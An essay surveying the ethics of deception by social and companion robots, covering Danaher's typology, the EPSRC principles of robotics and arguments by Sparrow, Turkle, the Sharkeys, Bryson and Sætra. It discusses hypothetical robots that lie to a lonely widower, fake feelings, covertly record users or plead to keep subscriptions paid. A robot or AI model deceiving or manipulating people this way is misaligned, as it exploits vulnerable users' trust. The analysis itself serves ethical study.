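# Deception, Tact and Hidden Influence in Social Robots

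## What robot deception is and where the rule against it came from

A social robot is a machine with a body, built to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. Some look like people, others like animals, and a few like household objects. Nearly all depend on lifelike cues, which are features such as eyes, a voice, a whimper or the words "I missed you" that prompt people to treat a robot as a living or feeling being. These cues make a robot easier to understand and more pleasant to live with, but they can also lead people to believe false things about the world, the robot itself, or whose interests it serves. Ethicists, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much of this is deception, and about whether robot deception is always wrong.

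Companion robots are now consumer products and, in parts of the United States, a public benefit. In May 2026 Colin Angle, former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a furry four-legged prototype called the Familiar. KSL NewsRadio carried a story in which Angle told reporters that his new company had avoided the shape of a human, dog or cat to avoid preconceptions. Its makers say it will learn a household's routines and moods, nuzzle an owner who seems stressed and coax people off their phones. Sales should begin in 2027, at prices close to the cost of keeping a pet, according to Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli firm Intuition Robotics, is already in people's homes. It resembles a small lamp, has no face, and starts conversations unprompted. A subscription costs $60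 a month after a $250 enrolment fee, but AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan and several other states give the robot to older residents free. Since March 2026 Washington State has paid for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of eligible recipients. Participants in an earlier pilot there used the robot about 60 times a day on average, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*.

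### Deception, lies and tact

Suppose a widower asks his companion robot whether his daughter has phoned today. She has not.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without words. The robot could deceive him by playing its incoming-call tone for two seconds, so that he thinks somebody tried to ring. A lie is a statement meant to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, such as "Yes, and she wants you to renew my subscription." A white lie aims to spare feelings or smooth a social moment rather than take advantage of the hearer, as in "She tried, but the line was busy." A misleading truth, which philosophers also call paltering, is a true statement chosen to leave a false impression. The robot might answer, "She rang while you were in the garden," when that call came last Tuesday. Tact is care over what to say, when and how, so as not to hurt the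 hearer needlessly, and it need not involve any falsehood. A tactful robot could reply, "Not yet today. Shall we ring her?"

Real cases are harder to classify. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*, a philosophical guide to the subject, discusses an example from the robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. A friend asks what you thought of their poem, and you reply that they must have put a lot of work into it. Isaac and Bridewell regard the reply as an evasion that stays within the normal standards of conversation. Whether it is tact or a misleading truth seems to depend on what the friend ends up believing. A friend who recognises the polite evasion learns something true about what you thought of the poem, while one who takes the remark as praise is misled.

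Scholars also disagree about whether deception requires intention. Philosophers usually define deception partly by the deceiver's beliefs and aims. Danaher points out that this works badly for robots, because whether a robot has beliefs and aims is one of the things it may mislead people about. One alternative is to consider only the effect on the person. Another is to consider the intentions of the people who designed or deployed the robot. Suppose a woman with dementia takes a robot cat for a live one, although nobody meant her to. The robot has deceived her if effects are enough, but if deception requires an intention, she has made a mistake, though perhaps one that the designers should have foreseen.

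### Danaher's definition and his three kinds

Danaher's own definition takes the problem of intention into account. He starts from Isaac and Bridewell's theory of deceptive speech, which borrows from the philosopher of language Paul Grice. In conversation, people ordinarily expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion needs. On Isaac and Bridewell's account, a speaker deceives by breaking whichever of these expectations apply, to serve some further purpose. This explains how a true statement can deceive, since the widower expects an answer about today and gets one about Tuesday.

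Danaher widens the theory to cover looks and behaviour as well as speech, and arrives at three conditions. A robot deceives when:

1. it uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike cue;
2. the signal violates the norms or expectations that people usually attach to it, most often by being false or misleading;
3. this serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party.

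The last condition separates deception from error. If the robot forecasts sunshine because its data feed has failed, it gives its owner a false belief but does not deceive him in Danaher's sense, because the error serves no purpose. If it falsely predicts rain so that he will stay indoors and keep talking to it, all three conditions hold. The purpose does not have to be the robot's own. Danaher's example is *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Cyrano writes the love letters that a handsomer man presents as his own. Danaher thinks people should ask whose motives any robot's signals serve.

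For a commercial product, the third condition may not exclude very much, since manufacturers usually give a robot big eyes and a warm voice to get people to accept it, use it and pay for it. Whether the robot is deceptive therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which is deeply disputed because nobody has settled which norms apply to a robot's whimper. One could hold that a whimper indicates pain, in which case every whimpering robot without feelings breaks the norm. Or one could hold that it indicates only how the robot will behave next, in which case a robot that behaves consistently breaks no norm. Danaher is closer to the second position, and so denies that simulated feeling is usually deceptive.

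He then sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about.

External-state deception is deception about the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a medical robot that misleads a patient about their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need. The phantom phone call is another example. Danaher considers this kind of deception important in practice but not philosophically special, because he would hold a robot to the same moral standards as a human who misled someone about the same facts.

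In superficial-state deception, a robot signals that it has an ability or inner state it lacks. Painted eyes on a robot that cannot see are a simple example. Critics worry more about robots that cry, laugh or express concern for their users without feeling anything. Even a sympathetic observer can find it hard to describe such machines without implying that they have feelings. Banino writes of the Familiar that "to all intents and purposes, it learns how to care", and soon reminds readers that it is a machine.

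In hidden-state deception, the signal conceals an ability or state that the robot does have. The standard example, which Danaher takes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher considers hidden-state deception the most serious of the three types and calls it a form of betrayal.

Danaher complains that earlier writers ran the last two together under the label "dishonest anthropomorphism", though either can occur without the other. The robot that looks away while it films may have eyes that can see, so it hides an ability without faking one. A robot with painted eyes and no camera only fakes an ability.

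Whether a robot like ElliQ deceives its users can depend largely on what they know. ElliQ's daily questions keep users company. According to Fierce Healthcare, its software also estimates how well they manage everyday tasks, assesses their risk of falling, looks for changes in behaviour and helps health plans complete their assessments. Dor Skuler, head of Intuition Robotics, told AARP that the robot does nothing without the user's permission. If users understand what they have agreed to, nothing is hidden. A robot that did the same work but presented its questions as mere small talk could reasonably be accused of hidden-state deception.

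### The 2010 retreat

The rule that robots should not deceive vulnerable users came from a September 2010 retreat whose participants had not been asked to write rules. Two British public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held the retreat on robotics for experts from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who took part, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the funders feared the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told participants that this would be a severe threat to the economy. The funders wanted the press to pay less attention to people who spread fear of robots and more to how safe robots could be. The academics wanted something to show for their time, and spent much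 of the final day drafting rules.

Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, wrote the first draft of the rules on the back of an envelope, without a rule about deception, and published it the same week as *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010). Under her three laws, nobody should design robots mainly to kill, except for national security; humans are responsible for what robots do and should keep them within the law; and robots are products, whose makers must ensure they are safe and secure. A small group that included Bryson and the roboticist Alan Winfield then added two more laws, one on transparency and one on identifying the person responsible for a robot. When a reader objected that existing law could handle all this, Edwards largely agreed, but thought the two additions went a little beyond it.

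Edwards's post also records the worry behind the transparency rule. She wrote that robots could increasingly make unwary people, such as dementia patients, believe the robots were truly alive, and she imagined children so taken with a robot dog that the real one starved. Bryson recalls that the participants, not the funders, insisted that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do, though they knew this would annoy some of their colleagues. By her account, the academics were strikingly unanimous about the greatest moral hazard: robots are charismatic, people are eager to see themselves in machines, and companies and governments could exploit the resulting confusion, which everyone present had witnessed.

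The drafters also meant to correct Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them, and preserve themselves where that does not conflict with the first two. The group thought rules should instead address the people who design, sell and use robots, because it saw robots as tools that cannot follow a rule or be held responsible for breaking one. *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011) announced the draft in May 2011, when *New Scientist* carried an article about it. The EPSRC published the five principles on its website that year, but they did not appear in print until 2017. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that by then a workshop of researchers had reviewed the principles and agreed unanimously that they needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process".

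### The fourth principle

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) contains the full text with the drafters' commentary. Each principle is written twice, once in semi-legal language and once for a general audience. In the semi-legal version of the fourth principle, robots are "manufactured artefacts" which "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent". The general version begins with the same statement about artefacts, but its rule is that the "illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users".

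The two versions of the rule differ in scope. The semi-legal version covers deceptive design of any sort, so it could apply to a concealed camera as easily as to a fake whimper, and it also requires transparency. The general version omits that requirement and covers only the false impression that a robot has feelings or purposes, which is roughly what Danaher would later call superficial-state deception. If a robot looked away from an old man while filming him so that its maker could sell the footage, it would fairly clearly violate the semi-legal version. Under the general version, one would have to argue that the averted gaze is an illusion of intent. But the general version's looser wording is broader in one respect, because it covers how people use the illusion as well as how they design it. It could apply to a salesman who exploits a customer's affection for a robot that its designers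 built in good faith.

The drafters begin their commentary with the benefits of the illusion: robot toys may give pleasure, comfort and a kind of companionship to people who cannot keep a pet. They call it permissible, and sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as owners and everyone else who deals with the robot have some means of learning its true nature and "perhaps" the real purpose its maker built it for. They say users must have a way to "lift the curtain", an image from *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the great wizard turns out to be a man working levers behind a curtain.

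Boden and colleagues feared that once someone had grown attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for meeting them. Companion robots now come with monthly fees, and a robot that begged its owner to keep paying because it would be frightened in the dark would be very close to what they had in mind.

They admit that this was the hardest of the five rules to express and that they spent a great deal of time on the wording. They were also unsure how to put it into practice. They suggest that every robot might carry a visible bar-code, or that owners might be able to look up a robot's functions in a database. Under the fifth principle, on legal responsibility, they suggest a searchable online licence that would name the manufacturer and the responsible owner and could also list the robot's functions.

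The rule forbids deceptive design only when it exploits vulnerable users. The white lie about the busy phone line deceives the widower, who may well be vulnerable, but it does not exploit him, so the rule does not forbid it. The rule's scope also depends on who counts as vulnerable, which the drafters never define. Edwards mentions children and the elderly, but the commentary's example assumes only that the user is attached to the robot, and healthy adults can form such attachments too. On a broad reading, attachment alone makes a user vulnerable.

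The transparency requirement is wider in one way, since the drafters extend it to anyone who deals with a robot. But it only gives people a right to find out the truth, so a robot can constantly give a false impression and still comply, provided the truth is available somewhere. That works for a curious adult, or for a child whose parent can consult the register, which is the drafters' example. It does little for a person with dementia who has no reason to suspect that the impression is false. The rule therefore doesn't cover Edwards's original worry, about patients who believe a robot is alive, if nobody is exploiting them and the label on the robot's base is accurate.

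The principle also addresses people, not machines. Boden and colleagues call their list rules for "robotics (not robots)", and the second principle makes humans the responsible agents. If a robot falsely tells the widower that his daughter rang, they would ask who built it to say such things and who stood to gain. Responsibility was easier to assign when designers wrote a robot's lines in advance. Intuition Robotics has since added large language models to ElliQ, and these compose sentences that no designer has seen. The drafters did expect robots that learn, and said that designers would sometimes have to think ahead, so designers are presumably responsible for how they choose, test and restrict the system. Skuler told AARP that ElliQ has guardrails to stop it saying anything inappropriate. The fourth principle largely leaves the company to judge whether "I missed you" is inappropriate.

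The principles also have no legal force. The drafters called them a living document, meant to inform debate rather than serve as hard-and-fast law. Bryson argues that they are still policy, because a substantial part of the field agreed on them and they appeared on government web pages. She would like them to become law but has not found out how that might happen. A British standard from 2016 does list deception, intentional or not, as a hazard. Bryson also reads the fourth principle more broadly than its wording strictly supports. She thinks it should keep owners from investing too much in their machines, even if nobody has exploited them. An owner might, for instance, hire a house-sitter so that the robot will not be lonely.

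## The case that robots should not deceive

An owner who hires a house-sitter to keep a robot from getting lonely wastes money, because the robot cannot be lonely. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that an owner this attached to a machine also makes a moral mistake, and that whoever encouraged the attachment makes a worse one. Other critics are more concerned with the consequences of the mistake, or with who profits from it. These arguments support different rules, so it matters which of them succeed.

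### A duty to see the world as it is

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote mainly about AIBO, a plastic robot dog with six programmed "emotions". Sony, its maker, advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow suspected that most of its 90,000 or so buyers just wanted a cool toy, and he had no quarrel with them. He objected to an idea then popular among roboticists, which was to give such machines to lonely old people as companions. His argument runs as follows:

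1. Robots feel nothing, and for the foreseeable future they will only imitate feeling.
2. A person can get the main benefits of a pet from a robot only by believing, consciously or not, that it returns their affection.
3. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately, at least when a delusion would lead them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
4. Therefore people who enjoy a robot's affection as they would a dog's fail in that duty, and anyone who gives them the robot intending or foreseeing this does them a wrong.

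"Worthless" is a strong word, since the owner's pleasure is real, but Sparrow thinks the value of a feeling depends on whether its object deserves it. People can be kind or cruel to a dog because it has experiences they can share and needs they can meet or neglect. He argues that nobody can be kind to a robot, any more than to a rock. He adds that a pet's demands are much of the reason people care about it. Many people would gladly do without those demands. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes admirers of a new robot dog who like the idea of a pet that needs no feeding and does not die, and one who is grateful not to have to clean up after it.

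Sparrow judges owners mildly. He calls the duty weak, allows that some self-deception may even be virtuous, and concedes that "unethical" is perhaps too dramatic a word for someone who is merely foolish. He puts more blame on designers and manufacturers who copy the behaviour of real animals to win affection. He accepts giving someone a robot dog as entertainment, as he would a television or a spinning top. He also says his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

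The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that affection for a robot requires a false belief, because most owners say they know it is a machine. Sparrow replies that if they really love the robot as they would a pet, they must hold the false belief subconsciously. This is hard to test, because any sign of love then counts as evidence of delusion. Bryson doubts that emotional engagement needs deception, because people become deeply involved with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no minds. She considers this an empirical question. If she is right, a robot could comfort someone who believes nothing false about it, and Sparrow's argument would not apply to that person.

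Sparrow later put more emphasis on well-being. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, calls the failure to see the world accurately a "minor" moral failure. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. A man whose friends secretly despise him lacks something he wanted, however content he feels. By the same reasoning, a robot that makes people happy only by deceiving them has not given them what they wanted, and Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that it harms them.

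Both works rely on a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Sparrow's version, a family connects its grandparents to a machine that gives them convincing experiences of parties, ballroom dancing and downhill skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room with little human contact. He expects few readers to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agree to it. But the machine replaces a whole life, while a robot cat might fill an hour of the afternoon, so the example is a stronger argument against robots that replace human company than against robots that add to it.

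### Companionship with nobody on the other side

In a nursing home outside Boston, a woman whose son had broken off contact with her decided that Paro, a furry robot seal, was depressed as well. She stroked it and told it that things were tough out there. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who was studying how old people respond to robots, described the scene in the *London Review of Books* and remarked that Paro "understood nothing". Her objection, which she developed over several works, goes roughly like this:

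1. In a relationship it matters what each party feels, and not only what one of them feels.
2. Social robots make eye contact, follow people's movements and react to touch, and these cues make people feel that something cares about them.
3. Robots neither understand people nor care about them.
4. Therefore a robot offers only a performance of companionship, and people who accept it are settling for less than the real thing.

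*Alone Together* (Turkle, 2011) calls this a "fundamentally deceitful exchange". Yet Turkle's argument does not require anyone to hold a false belief. One resident, Andy, assured her that his robot doll was a toy and not really alive, then told it he loved it, asked whether it loved him, and eventually named it after his ex-wife. Children behave similarly. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes a study in which thirty children aged 5 to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how Cog tracked eyes and imitated movement, ending with the robot shown as a list of instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

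Turkle fears that people will lower their standards for care. At a 2005 symposium on "caring machines", she asked whether the title implied that machines could care. Some participants said they meant taking care of people, not caring about them. A physician said a machine that talks to the lonely was the "same thing" as one that cuts toenails. Turkle thinks the two senses of "care" are worth keeping separate, because a nursing home has less reason to provide people once a machine's performance of caring counts as care. She does not object to robots that deliver medicine or detect falls.

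When roboticists say there are too few carers, she answers with a question she heard from children: don't we have people for these jobs? She thinks the shortage results from choices about money and time. That is a fair reply to a government planning its care budget, but it does not help a resident who has nobody to talk to this evening.

Turkle's fieldwork is good evidence that people respond strongly to robots, but weaker evidence that the response harms them. Andy found his doll a comfort. Most residents preferred talking to her research team over spending time with a robot, which suggests that they had not forgotten the difference between people and robots. She mostly poses the harm as a question, asking whether robots might be good for us only in the "feel good" sense. Bryson's comparison with fiction raises another objection, since readers who weep over a character in a novel receive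 nothing back either. Turkle's distinction between robots and older toys offers a partial answer. A child can imagine a teddy bear feeling anything, but a robot that cries "Hug me!" makes its own demands, which pulls people into acting as though it had feelings.

### Deception that does damage

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, do not object to illusions as such. They accept that show robots are fun and that Paro can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by what it does:

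1. A robot deceives people if its looks or behaviour lead them to believe that it feels, cares or understands when it does not, whatever its makers intended.
2. Deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, even if the deceiver means well.
3. False beliefs about robots can lead people to neglect one another, confide in a machine, or trust it with decisions that it cannot make competently.
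4. Therefore robot deception is wrong where it has effects like these, though not where it is harmless.

Some harms come from believing that a robot cares. Children might come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them and puts up with their selfishness, and so miss the give and take of friendship. Older people might neglect human relationships, or tell the robot things they would not want others to know. Their families might visit less because they assume the robot provides enough company.

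Other harms come from overestimating a robot's understanding. A school short of staff might let a robot judge whether a child has behaved badly. A robot looking after children would have to distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster, and programmers cannot foresee every such case.

The Sharkeys call the risks to children "inevitably speculative". They cite toddlers who bonded with a robot over five months in a day-care centre, and adults who grew attached to bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners, but those cases don't show that the attachment did damage. Their evidence of severe damage is indirect, and comes from children in Romanian orphanages who had little human contact and from Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, in which infant monkeys had only artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. Both show what happens to infants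 who have no loving carers, not what happens to infants who have a robot as well as loving carers.

The Sharkeys reply that nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment, which would leave babies or children with robots for long periods. They also think people should try to foresee harms before robots become too entrenched to remove, and would require manufacturers to prove that sensitive uses are safe. This seems right for babies, because the possible damage is severe and parents lose little by waiting. It is much less persuasive for a healthy adult who wants a robot cat.

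A further difficulty is that some of these harms do not depend on deception. Turkle met a man called Tim, whose mother spent her days in a smoky nursing-home lounge until Turkle's project brought a Paro for her to talk to. Tim knew what the robot was, and he was grateful because Paro made it "easier to walk out that door". Sparrow and Sparrow note that staff account for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and they expect managers to use robots to employ fewer people. In such homes the cleaners often provide much of the human contact. A cleaning robot deceives nobody, but it could deprive a resident of the day's only conversation. The loss of human company is therefore a reason to restrict how care homes use robots, including those that do not deceive.

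### One-way bonds and the people who could exploit them

Bryson is more concerned about the people behind the robot. She defends the fourth principle partly as a guard against manipulation by companies and governments. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz made a related argument in 2011 about "unidirectional" emotional bonds, in which a person is attached to a robot that feels nothing in return. As Sharkey and Sharkey report, Scheutz warned that a company could use such a bond to get people to buy its products. Put together, the argument is:

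1. People bond readily with robots, although robots cannot bond with them.
2. Robots serve the purposes of the people and organisations that make, own or control them.
3. People who mistake a robot for a friend can easily forget whose purposes it serves, and so are easier to manipulate.
4. Therefore nobody should use the illusion to exploit people, and makers should keep a robot's machine nature plain.

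Besides sales pressure, Bryson worries that a family may come to treat a robot as a pet or a trusted relative and forget how perfectly it can pass on what it sees and hears. She also fears that people who think of robots as independent beings will blame the machine for damage that its manufacturer or operator caused, which would make it easier for a company to escape responsibility.

Bryson answers two objections from roboticists. Some say that robots must deceive to relieve loneliness. She does not rule this out entirely, but she would first want experiments to show that nothing else works, and would then weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. Others object that, under the principle, robots could never be more than ordinary machines. She replies that a robot is by definition something people made, and that if its nature changed, a transparent design would communicate the new nature.

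The case against exploitation is strong and doesn't depend on a theory about authentic feeling, but it gives less support to the idea that transparency will protect people. The children who had seen Cog's workings went straight back to trying to win it over, and soldiers who grow fond of a bomb-disposal robot know that someone is steering it by remote control. A robot that whimpered whenever its owner tried to cancel a subscription might stop the owner from cancelling, even if the owner knew why it was whimpering. A paper listed by Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design, argues that designers could build manipulative tricks from websites and apps into social robots, using people's one-way bonds with the robots to steer them into actions they did not intend. A rule that required only disclosure would still allow much of this manipulation.

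### Trust between people

Deceptive robots might also harm people who never meet one. Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that such robots could make people trust each other less, and suggests two ways this might happen. The faster is through ordinary learning. People who find that a robot has deceived them become warier of robots, and perhaps of other people too. The slower is through culture and even evolution. If robots exploit people who respond warmly to social cues, those who respond less warmly will do better, and over time societies may become less trusting.

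The slower process could occur even if nobody notices the deception. Sætra, who works at Østfold University College in Norway, focuses mainly on what he calls partial deception, in which a person knows a robot is a machine but cannot help reacting to it as if it were alive. Eye contact between people tends to build trust. He argues that if robots use eye contact merely to get a response, it becomes a less valuable signal, and responding to it in the usual way may become harmful.

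He does not want to eliminate all deception, which he regards as part of films, games and good manners. But he thinks even white lies have a downside. If someone always tells their partner that an outfit looks good, the partner can no longer rely on their opinion of outfits.

Sætra acknowledges that the size of the effect needs further research. The argument also has an obvious gap, because people may learn to distrust robots without distrusting their neighbours, much as they ignore advertisements and still believe their friends. Sætra also cites experiments in which well-meant lies increased trust in certain games. The evolutionary part of the argument is especially remote, since it would take many generations and companion robots may be very different by then.

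### Dignity

Sparrow and Sparrow also appeal to Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves, which here means as people with their own purposes and not as objects to manage. They argue that anyone who sets out to deceive an old man, even to make him happy, manipulates him for a goal that someone else has chosen. As stated, the argument applies to any intended deception, so it would rule out a nurse's white lie as well as a robot's fake affection. This makes it the broadest argument against robot deception, and probably the hardest to accept in full.

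Their other point about dignity concerns recognition. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put a chair and the cleaner moves it, another person has taken her wishes seriously. A robot could move the chair but could not give her that recognition. Turkle heard a similar complaint from a nurse at a 2009 meeting at MIT. The nurse and her colleagues had worked hard to stop people treating the old as children, and Paro looked to her like "a new and fancier teddy bear".

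Respecting old people presumably also means letting them decide for themselves. Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question experts, discuss the matter at length and then vote. The options would have to include better human care, since a choice between a robot and nobody would be a false one. They expect such a group to reject most of the proposed roles for robots. But the proposal is somewhat at odds with Sparrow's earlier view that the grandparents' consent would not make the simulator acceptable. If a well-informed group voted for robot companions, he would have to say whether the vote made them acceptable.

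### If the user is happy and unharmed

In one hypothetical case, a 90-year-old woman believes that her robot cat loves her. Her family visits as often as before, the cat sends no data to anyone, nobody charges her for it, and she never learns the truth.

| Argument | What it rules out | Does it apply to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's duty to see accurately | Robots meant to win affection through false beliefs, but not toys | Yes |
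| Sparrow and Sparrow on well-being | Comfort that depends on false beliefs | Yes; they would deny that she is unharmed |
| Turkle on companionship | Robots as companions, even for users who know what they are | Yes |
| Sharkey and Sharkey on harm | Harmful deception only | No |
| Bryson and Scheutz on manipulation | Exploiting the bond; for Bryson, also hiding the robot's machine nature | Only Bryson's demand for transparency |
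| Sætra on trust | Deception that weakens trust between people | Perhaps, because the harm would fall on others |
| Kantian respect | All intended deception | Yes, if someone meant to deceive her |

The arguments that still apply to her assume that something can be bad for a person, or wrong her, without ever making her feel worse. Many people accept this about someone whose spouse is secretly unfaithful. Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter will reject it and should side with the Sharkeys, whose argument depends on evidence about how robots affect people.

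The case against deception is harder to make for people with dementia. A woman who can no longer tell a robot cat from a live one cannot have a duty to do so. Sparrow could reply that he blames whoever gave her the cat expecting her to be fooled, not her. But her carers must still decide whether to withhold something that calms her. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a therapy in which people with dementia look after ordinary baby dolls. Many come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some offer it their own bed. It would be cruel for a carer to take the doll away to correct that belief.

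The well-being argument is somewhat stronger, because she may have cared all her life about having real company, and the cat does not provide it. This shows that comfort cannot replace company, but comfort may still have value. Sparrow and Sparrow agree that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. Turkle would reply that dementia is often frightening, so these patients may need more human attention than anyone else. She also asks whom society will assign machines to next. Her reply is a good reason not to let the cat replace visits, but a general duty to see the world as it is seems too strict when the visitors have gone home and the woman is distressed.

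### Who counts as vulnerable

The fourth principle seems to avoid these problems by protecting only vulnerable users, but its drafters did not define that group. The Sharkeys mention babies, young children and older people with cognitive limitations, who often depend on others to make decisions for them. Yet their list of robot uses that need special scrutiny also includes uses with "vulnerable older people", which assumes that someone already knows which older people are vulnerable. They also cite evidence that lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in things. Anyone can be lonely, and companion robots are supposed to treat loneliness.

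If attachment to a robot is enough to make someone vulnerable, the word "vulnerable" barely narrows the principle, which becomes a general ban on exploiting people through deceptive design. A more useful reading would tie vulnerability to a particular risk. A lonely accountant is unlikely to mistake a robot cat for a live one, but might well keep paying for it because it seems to need him. A child may be at no risk of paying for the cat but could still tell it family secrets. A regulator would then ask what a given robot could lead its likely users to believe or do, and would not need a fixed list of vulnerable groups.

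The word "deceptive" is just as open to interpretation. Prescott points out in *Robots are not just tools* that Sparrow and Sparrow regard any robot companion as deceptive because they believe no robot can be a genuine social partner. Under their definition, the fourth principle could make robot companions inherently unethical, which its drafters did not intend.

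## The view that lifelike robots mostly do not deceive

Several philosophers reject any definition of deception that makes every robot companion deceptive. They accept that people can build robots that deceive, but deny that a pair of eyes, a warm voice or a whimper deceives anyone merely because it belongs to a machine. Some of their arguments depend on what the designers intended, and others on what people are doing when they talk to a robot. John Danaher's argument depends on how people know that someone else has feelings.

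### An intended false belief

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper worked on the ethics of a European project to adapt a robot as a home companion for older people. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017) they are sceptical about how the fourth principle applies to such robots. They define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs", which Sharkey and Sharkey quote and reject. Philosophers usually define deception in a similar way, though Cohen (2020) disputes the usual definition too in *Manipulation and Deception*.

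By this definition, Paro, the furry robot seal, does not deceive the people who stroke it. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress. It can do that for people who know it is a robot, so nobody needs them to believe it is a real seal. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, had earlier described part of what such robots offer as "presence", meaning that a person in the same room as the robot no longer feels alone. A child in bed can get this from a cuddly toy, even one worn down to a lump of cloth.

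Emily Collins similarly argues that the developers of animal-like robots do not set out to convince users that the robots are alive. In *Vulnerable users* (2017), she also criticizes the wording of the fourth principle. She considers the whole principle misleading because its drafters left "deceptive", "vulnerable" and "machine nature" undefined.

Sorell and Draper define deception narrowly. They require an intention to deceive, and they look for only one false belief, that the robot is a real person or animal. Few people believe that for long. But the Sharkeys worry more about the belief that a robot feels something or cares, which a person can have while knowing it is a machine. Some manufacturers have deliberately encouraged this belief. When Sony advertised a robot dog with "real emotions and instincts", it was at least attempting to deceive, even by a definition that requires intention.

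The Care-O-bot, the robot in Sorell and Draper's own project, is a harder case. It carries a tablet on which a simple face can show "worry" about the user, "pleasure" when she cooperates and "displeasure" when she is impatient. The designers wanted to help isolated people keep up their social skills by giving them something to treat with a little consideration. They could fairly say that this requires no false belief. Drivers slow down for a roadside sign that shows a frowning face to speeding cars, and they don't think the sign is upset. But a user who apologises because she thinks she has hurt the robot's feelings has acquired a false belief that nobody intended. Whether she has been deceived depends on whether deception requires intention.

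### Moths, dolls and foreseen mistakes

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception does not require intent, and begin with examples from animals. Dark peppered moths became common in polluted areas because predators found them harder to see. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but has the markings of a monarch butterfly, which birds recognise as inedible. Researchers call both deception, although neither insect intends to deceive.

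Defenders of the intention requirement could respond well by relaxing it slightly, so that a signal deceives if someone meant it to mislead or if it exists because it misleads. Moths and butterflies have no intentions, but their colouring has a function, because it spread by misleading birds. A stone that happens to look like a tortoise has no such history, and few people would call it deceptive.

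That concession could count against robot makers. Suppose a company tests several whimpers and keeps the one that sells the most robots, and that whimper sells the most because buyers think the robot is suffering. The whimper then exists for the same sort of reason as the butterfly's markings, even if everyone in the company only wanted a popular product.

The Sharkeys' human examples are people with dementia who take an ordinary baby doll for a baby, and men who believe that a motionless sex doll is in love with them. The manufacturers probably intended neither belief, and toymakers do not depend on confused adults for their sales, so function does not explain these cases either. One can reply that these people are mistaken but that nobody has deceived them. Otherwise a wax apple deceives the guest who tries to eat it, and calling something deceptive no longer implies that anyone did anything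 wrong.

The Sharkeys appeal to the philosopher Sissela Bok, who held that someone who passes on false information in good faith does not lie, though the hearer may still be deceived. Ordinary English seems to allow both views, since people say that appearances can deceive without implying that anyone is at fault. The dispute here is largely about the word "deception". The Sharkeys do not think all deception is wrong, so they can call the doll deceptive and still approve of it.

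The dispute becomes more substantial when someone knows how a person will respond. A carer who saw a patient cradle a doll as her baby yesterday can predict that she will do the same today, and cannot appeal to the toymaker's innocent intentions. Philosophers distinguish between what people intend and what they only foresee. A dentist foresees that a filling will hurt but does not intend the pain. A rough test for intention is whether the plan would fail without the foreseen effect.

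This test gives different results for different patients. If a patient calls Paro a clever robot and still strokes it happily, the carer has achieved everything she wanted, so any false belief would have been a side effect. But if a doll calms another patient only because the patient thinks it is her baby, safe in her arms, the carer's plan depends on that false belief, and it is hard to see how the carer could deny intending it. The same would be true of Paro if it soothed someone only because they took it for a living animal.

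Care staff told Quartz, for *Robots could save the world from its aging problem*, that they introduce Paro factually. Some explain that it is a robot, while others just say "this is Paro". The shorter introduction is true, but it does not correct a patient who already thinks Paro is an animal. Redmalm and colleagues point out in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting such a patient can work against the robot's purpose and call her competence into question, so both lying and telling the truth may damage the carer's relationship with the patient.

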